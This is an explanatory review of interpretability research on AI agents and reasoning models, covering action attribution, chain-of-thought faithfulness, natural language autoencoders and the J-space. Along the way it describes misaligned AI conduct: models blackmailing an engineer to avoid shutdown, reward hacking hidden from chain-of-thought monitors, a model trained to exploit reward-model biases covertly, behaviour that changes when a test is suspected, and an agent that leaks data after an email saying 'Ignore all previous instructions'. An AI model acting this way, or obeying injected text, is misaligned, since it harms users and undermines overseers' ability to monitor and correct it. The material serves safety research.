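Suppose the probability of the refund is 1% given only the customer's question, 60% given the memory as well, and 66% after the model's next passage of reasoning. The memory's gain is log(0.60/0.01) ≈ 4.1, and the reasoning's gain is log(0.66/0.60) ≈ 0.1. The memory therefore gets nearly all the credit, even though the reasoning came last.

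The method then scores each sentence in the most influential components by adding two measures. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second is how close the action's probability given only that sentence comes to its probability given the longer history.

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs they had designed themselves. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an assistant leaked private data after reading an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", and the method picked out that sentence. Overall, all five human annotators had also chosen the method's top-ranked sentence 94% of the time. But the sample was small, and a careful reader could spot the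 causes in these runs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a much larger test from 1,351 runs. With the help of language models, they labelled one earlier component in each run as the main cause of a particular action. They compared the incremental method above with leave-one-out, which removes one component from the complete history and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first:

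| Action to explain | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

The methods can disagree partly because they treat repeated information differently. If a user gives an account number and the agent repeats it in its plan, the incremental method credits the user's message, because the plan adds little. Leave-one-out may credit neither the message nor the plan, because removing one leaves the number in the other. Activation patching has the same difficulty when either of two components is enough to produce the output.

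Both methods did worse when the cause lay further back. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of cases where it came immediately before the action, but in only 37% of the others. This is a serious weakness because people most need help finding the cause in long runs. The labels are also open to dispute, as Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have several plausible explanations.

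Labelling a single main cause may be a mistake. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the airline's policy explains why it was allowed to cancel, while the customer's message explains which booking it chose. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action rested on, where a detail came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour.

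Their method answers a question about an action by comparing the action with an alternative that lacks the detail being asked about. For a booking number, the alternative might be to proceed without committing to that number. The method computes which words in the history most affect the model's preference between the two, then gives more weight to words related to the question. A system built on three small models found the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that just read the history and answered.

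The small models didn't take the actions themselves, so the method works even when a company keeps the acting model's weights secret. Some small models even ranked the sources better than the acting model did. This makes sense if the benchmark measures where information in the record came from, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from the causes inside the acting model. An auditor checking whether a cancellation had a basis in policy may need nothing more, but can't determine from the score whether the agent would have cancelled the booking anyway.

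### Finding the sentences that steer a chain of thought

The methods so far keep the recorded action fixed and calculate how likely it is under different histories. They don't let the model continue from a changed history, where it might act differently. This matters a great deal for a chain of thought, because changing a sentence near the start can lead to an entirely different argument.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, with an average length of 144 sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they did the following:

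1. Cut the chain just before S, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut it just after S and do the same.
3. From the first group, keep only the continuations that start with a sentence different in meaning from S. Otherwise, the comparison would partly be between S and paraphrases of S.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p(a) is the share of answer a without S and q(a) its share with S, then

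importance of S = Σₐ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

The question about 66666 is one of their problems, and the model did initially pursue the answer 20. Suppose that S is "Wait, the first 6 is only 110 in binary", and that the continuations give these answers (the sentence and the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Without S | With S |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30% | 90% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |

The importance of S is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03. A sentence that made no difference to the answers would score 0.

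Now suppose the next sentence is "So there are 20 − 1 = 19 bits." An older test interrupts the chain and forces the model to answer at once. The model might answer 20 if interrupted before this sentence and 19 if interrupted after it, so the subtraction looks decisive. But resampling gives the sentence a score near zero, because once the model has mentioned the missing zero, it will almost always do the subtraction. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

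They also found that some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, usually ones in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks a result. But the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22 on average). Blocking attention to a sentence gave results that also correlated weakly with those from resampling (0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together). The methods are meant to measure somewhat different things, and resampling is noisy, so a perfect match was unlikely. Still, the internal evidence supports the general pattern more than the score of any particular sentence. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences can require 14,400 continuations.

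#### Ideas that come back

If a model doesn't write an idea now, it may also write it a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly in *Thought Branches* until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the chain. They define the idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure its importance using only the chains that no longer contain it.

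They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to protect themselves. The reasoning of four models included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Sentences of this kind were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail (their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out the plan to threaten him mattered more.

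The experiment suggests that the model wrote the sentences about self-preservation to justify a decision that didn't depend on them, although a reader of the chain might have taken self-preservation to be the cause. However, resampling removes only those sentences. The prompt still describes the threat to the model, so a tendency towards self-preservation could influence the decision without appearing in the text.

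Macar and colleagues also tried to reduce blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other chains, had little effect. When the researchers instead picked sentences with the same meaning from the model's own continuations at that point, the effect was much larger, and blackmail sometimes disappeared. If editing a chain by hand doesn't change the outcome, the reason may therefore be only that the inserted sentence didn't fit the chain.

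#### Scoring the steps of an agent

The same approach can find the step where an agent goes wrong. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, describe a household agent, running on Llama-2-7B in a text simulation, that had to place a roll of paper next to a toilet. It sensibly searched the shelves, then invented a drawer containing the paper. The final result shows only that the agent failed. To score each step, the researchers continued the run many times from that step and averaged the final rewards.

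They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether a step was on course. In the household tasks, the probes were right 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the step and the layer. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 test cases per step. In a second simulation, with science tasks, steering the activations towards success improved the agent's results by 1.1%, while more resource-intensive methods improved them by 2.8% to 6.8%. The probes may help detect a failing run early, but they don't explain why the agent invented a drawer. The earlier study of a web agent that invented buttons had much the same limitation.

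### Is the written reasoning itself an explanation?

Resampling takes a lot of work, and many researchers instead read the reasons the model has written down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

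They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors led to the decision, even if it leaves out minor details. They argue that chains of thought often fail to meet even this standard, so nobody should treat one as an explanation without further tests.

#### The evidence from hints

The simplest test adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Barez and colleagues report results from several groups. Yanda Chen and others found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In different tests by Chua and Evans, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which hadn't received the same training in reasoning. Such training seems to help, but R1's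 two rates show that the result also depends on the test.

Less obvious cues can have the same effect. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. Models picked up the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to wrong answers, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

A chain of thought can also contain an error that doesn't affect the model's answer. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. One possible reason for such gaps between the text and the computation is that a transformer does many things in parallel, such as recalling a fact while also calculating it, but text can describe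 only one thing at a time.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is another example. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, not the two separate paths in its attribution graph. This is weaker evidence about chains of thought because Haiku gave the description after answering, so the description couldn't have contributed to the answer.

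#### How an unmentioned hint works

Macar and colleagues examined how a hint affects a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with progressively more of the chain.

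The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence contained an obvious trick. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint.

These chains contributed to the answers, because they changed the outcome even after the hint was gone. But they left out the reason for their bias, so a person who checked every step could find them all reasonable and still not learn why the model had recalled the facts that favoured B.

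#### The case for reading it anyway

Hint tests may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write down that it used the hint. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to do part of the computation in the text. Barez and colleagues discuss work by Emmons and others, who found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed the chain of thought to complete the task. Zaman and Srivastava also caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

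A monitor, whether a person or another model, doesn't need a full explanation. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that chains of thought could reveal reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores it. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, that is enough reason to investigate. But a chain with no suspicious sentence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

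Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and object only to treating them as explanations without other evidence. They add that the benefit of writing out reasoning may not come entirely from the words. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler such as dots, which gave them more computation but no readable reasoning.

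#### What training does to the text

Training can also make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor. When Baker and colleagues included the monitor's judgment in the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

Training a model to write more faithful reasoning is also difficult. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and others tried penalising inconsistencies during training. This worked only partly, because on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that hadn't caused their answers.

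It is less clear whether reasoning becomes less informative as models become more capable. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which larger models gave less faithful explanations, and another in which they gave more faithful ones on ordinary questions. They also cite evidence that larger models are better at hiding the influence of a bias. If so, a low rate of visible problems in a newer model could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it writes less about its misbehavior.

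To tell these apart, researchers need evidence of the behaviour besides the chain of thought, such as a hint they planted or a log of the model's actions. If a model's reasons appear in neither its text nor its actions, researchers can still look for them in its activations.

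## Can interpretability read what a model represents but does not write?

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the blackmail test, in which an engineer who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But when researchers used a second model to translate Claude's activations into English, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

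If Opus 4.6 behaved well because it suspected a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would act in a real company. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is the best-studied example of content that may affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its text. Other examples are a plan, a guess about the user, and an intention to mislead a grader. To explain behaviour with such content, researchers have to show that the activations carry it and that it affects what the model does.

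### Asking questions about activations

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to train a linear probe to separate activations in tests from those in ordinary conversations, but the probe detects only the property someone thought to label.

LatentQA, a method by Pan and others, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The researchers get questions with known answers by instructing the target model to do something, such as bring up quantum mechanics, and taking activations from the conversation that follows. Karvonen and others call such question-answering models activation oracles. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, with the activations inserted into its prompt.

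An oracle can take a question like "Does the model think this is a test?", but the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

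### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save its residual stream at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. The activation verbalizer receives this vector in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
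3. The activation reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the vector came from, reads only the description and estimates the original vector.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the estimate closer to the original.

If h is the activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The reconstructor can learn from the gradient of this error. The verbalizer picks its words at random, so no gradient passes back to it through the text, and it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

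Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean, whatever the description, would score 0.

The loss doesn't reward readable text, and a verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense. So the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. This brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helped keep the descriptions readable.

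Those summaries came from prompting Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore learned how to write about thoughts by training on another model's guesses. When a description contains a first-person suspicion, the topic of the suspicion is better evidence of what the model represents than the wording is.

Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Auditors may not need to train a new NLA for each version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that one trained on the original model explains lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a longer transcript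 to describe.

### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

During its pre-release audit, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. It replied in Russian to a user who mentioned drinking vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned any other.

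The investigators suspected faulty training examples and found them. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, so the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. This strongly supports the descriptions, because the training data was independent evidence. It would also have been hard to think in advance of the right question to ask an oracle.

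Researchers can test a description's causal relevance by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation:

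h ← h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

At a high enough strength α, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the usual rhyme. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan mattered most at a different layer.

A second edit can't have worked simply by making the model more likely to output the words it added. With a system prompt offering a reward for even numbers, Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

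### Measuring evaluation awareness

No one can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, and a grader model marked the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs 97% of the time.

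Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often its method found signs that a model suspected it was being tested, in evaluations and in real use. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the coding test, the model never voiced this suspicion. The method also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took that 4% as the noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's text showed no awareness of being tested.

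These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 per transcript would flag 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26% of transcripts. A rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 26% confident, or that it suspects a test for most of the transcript. Sampling can also miss much of the model's awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't mention it.

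In the second comparison, the researchers steered the model with a direction computed from prompts that mentioned testing and prompts that didn't. The rate of flagged transcripts rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. But they added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result mainly shows that an NLA can detect this direction when it is present.

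Finally, they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. But rewriting also removes the exam format, and a description could mention that format even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions of format, but the researchers found that distinction hard to specify.

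Together, the comparisons make it likely that Opus 4.6 often represents the possibility of a test without mentioning it. These results support comparing conditions, but not estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

### Finding a hidden motive

A harder test used a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these behaviors, which was that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

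Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's advantage disappeared when auditors could search the early training documents, because a search for "reward model" usually turned up the Oxford study immediately. NLAs also didn't help auditors find more of the individual habits.

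The success rate is low for a practical audit, and two details of the test favoured the NLA. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals. They also built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, so it had learned about the Oxford study too and might have mentioned it from its own training when given an activation about chocolate. Such a mention would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't prove that the target model was representing the study.

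### Could the verbalizer be inventing the content?

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can write plausible text that is false. Training it together with the reconstructor can also reinforce false statements. Suppose the verbalizer names a particular Korean king whenever an activation concerns Korean court history. The reconstructor can learn that this name stands for the general topic, so the reconstruction error falls even though the input text never mentioned the king.

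Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. They used a language model to check such claims against the text and found that:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
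- Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean fewer of them. These checks also cover only claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested may be more or less reliable than a claim about Korean history, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

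The two models might also have developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

Another objection, which Jakkli and others call text inversion, is that a verbalizer may simply work out the nearby text from the activation and then comment on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of one base model, each with a different secret, received identical text, and the same verbalizer gave three different answers. The verbalizer came from the original base model and couldn't have learned the secrets in its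 own training, so the differences had to come from the activations.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the request, Qwen did better when it saw NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it saw the essay itself. The activations therefore contained clues that the model didn't use well when asked directly. This makes NLAs useful for finding hidden information, but information a model fails to use can't explain its behaviour.

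### Unspoken words and the J-space

The J-lens avoids a describing model altogether. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

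Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by Jₗ and converts the result into word scores the same way the model does at its last layer. Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what the activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in a single context.

Each token in the vocabulary then has its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance, but it had a disproportionate influence on some tasks.

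#### Swapping one concept for another

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "6". On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

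To test whether the J-space mattered more than other directions, the researchers found each unspoken concept by averaging activations, without the lens, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

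The model performed other tasks without relying on the J-space. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exams or sentiment classification, while the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

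#### Evaluation awareness as a cause

Gurnee and colleagues used the same technique to test whether evaluation awareness changes behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Open statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

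Suspecting a test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but it wasn't the main one, since without that suspicion the model still declined in 93% of runs and often gave ethical reasons. Even the smaller effect matters for safety testing, because a clean record of 0 out of 180 had hidden a tendency that appeared once the suspicion was gone.

The lens also supports some of the NLA results. In a set of audit transcripts, a lens score based on "fictional" and "simulation" at the start of Opus 4.6's turns distinguished positions the NLA had marked as aware from the other positions, with an AUC of 0.853. In the Haiku model with the hidden motive, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem, and neither word appeared in a comparison model. So the verbalizer's own memory probably doesn't fully explain its success in the audit.

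On the Russian reply, the NLA found Russian-related words before "vodka", but the lens showed none. The NLA may have detected something the lens can't express, or its output may have been a correct guess.

#### Is it a workspace?

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a model, because the model can report its contents, keep them active on request and use them for many tasks. For instance, swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed the capital, language and continent that a model named. But only 76 of 192 such swaps, which covered countries, animals, months and numbers, gave the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

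Part of the resemblance follows from the method, which selects directions by their effect on words, so we should expect a model to be able to report them. The results on unspoken reasoning are better evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't find the separate specialised processes the theory describes, and that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing "ignition". When the researchers blended the embeddings of two countries, the middle layers switched sharply from one country to the other, but the researchers are unsure how closely this matches the brain.

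Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the finding more narrowly, as a "reportable subframe" in a band of intermediate layers. They had discussed drafts of the paper with one of the researchers, and it changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether the model has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on this.

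The lens itself raises practical doubts. In the LessWrong discussion *a global workspace in language models*, users reported words in the early layers that seemed unrelated to the topic. The paper describes roughly the first third of the network as mostly unreadable, and it does not establish whether those layers lack the kind of concepts the lens reads or the lens fails to detect them. The lens also splits "blackmail" into fragments, because it has directions only for single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to read longer concepts.

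### Content without the computation

An NLA describes what one activation contains but doesn't explain how the model produced it. The J-lens is similarly limited. It may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space.

In one arithmetic problem from the Opus 4.6 audit, the correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged a calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

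The NLA's descriptions suggested what to look for, but they couldn't establish how the model reached 491 instead of the tool's result. The researchers drew an attribution graph to trace the competing paths. In the graph, features for "ends in 91", already active on the original question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes to describe such steps in words as well. Its natural language transcoder would use the outputs of an earlier and a later layer to explain what the layers between them computed. The method is still at an early stage, and its descriptions would need the same checks for made-up content as an NLA's.

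## How can we tell whether an explanation of a model's internals is true?

A natural language autoencoder can write a fluent description of something that isn't in the model, and methods that don't use words can be wrong in the same way. Some heatmaps for image classifiers barely changed when researchers randomised the classifier. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches examine the network's internals rather than its input, but they can also produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing.

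### Findings in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the photographs' emotional content. The error came from testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise, about 50 of them will still pass a 5% significance threshold.

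*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT whose weights were all random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether parts of its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant, and a simple probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

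A probe can predict a review's sentiment from the activations of a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. The word "awful", for example, changes the activations, and a probe can learn to recognise the change even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks and see how often they score as well as the trained one:

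p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks. If 7 of 100 do at least as well as the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

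The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the last layer. So the model did learn some geography in its layers, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

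Which parts of the model to randomise depends on the claim being tested. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. Sparse autoencoders need such comparisons too, since Heap and others found features that looked interpretable in randomly initialised transformers. But passing a comparison with a random network is only weak evidence for an explanation, since several incompatible explanations of the same model may all pass.

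### Two circuits for one function

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the kind available would determine its value. An explanation is non-identifiable if a contradictory explanation fits the evidence equally well.

The function exclusive-or, or XOR, shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to build it:

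- **Circuit A:** at least one input is 1, but not both.
- **Circuit B:** a is 1 without b, or b is 1 without a.

Suppose a network has four neurons that each output 0 or 1. Neuron h₁ detects "a or b", h₂ "a and b", h₃ "a without b", and h₄ "b without a". The network outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than ½.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Circuit A: h₁ − h₂ | Circuit B: h₃ + h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
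| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the network still works. Circuit A passes because the output is still right for every input when h₃ and h₄ are set to zero. Circuit B also passes, with h₁ and h₂ set to zero instead. Both circuits have two neurons, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between them, and there are no other inputs to try.

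Changing one neuron at a time does help. On the input (1, 0), if we set h₂ to 1, its normal value on (1, 1), circuit A alone would output 0, but the network outputs 1 because h₃ is still active. If we instead set only h₃ to 0, circuit B alone would output 0, but the network again outputs 1. A circuit with h₁, h₂ and h₃ would predict both results. But if we set h₂ to 1 on the input (0, 1), that circuit would output 0, while the network outputs 1 because h₄ is active. Only an explanation with all four neurons correctly predicts the network's output for all three changes and the four ordinary inputs.

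*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for an even simpler network, where two nodes each copy the input. Adding more interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations.

In 2025, Méloux and others looked for this problem in tiny networks trained to compute simple logical functions, where they could list every possible circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible circuits, even when they counted only those that were both faithful and as small as possible. They also found such circuits in networks that behaved randomly.

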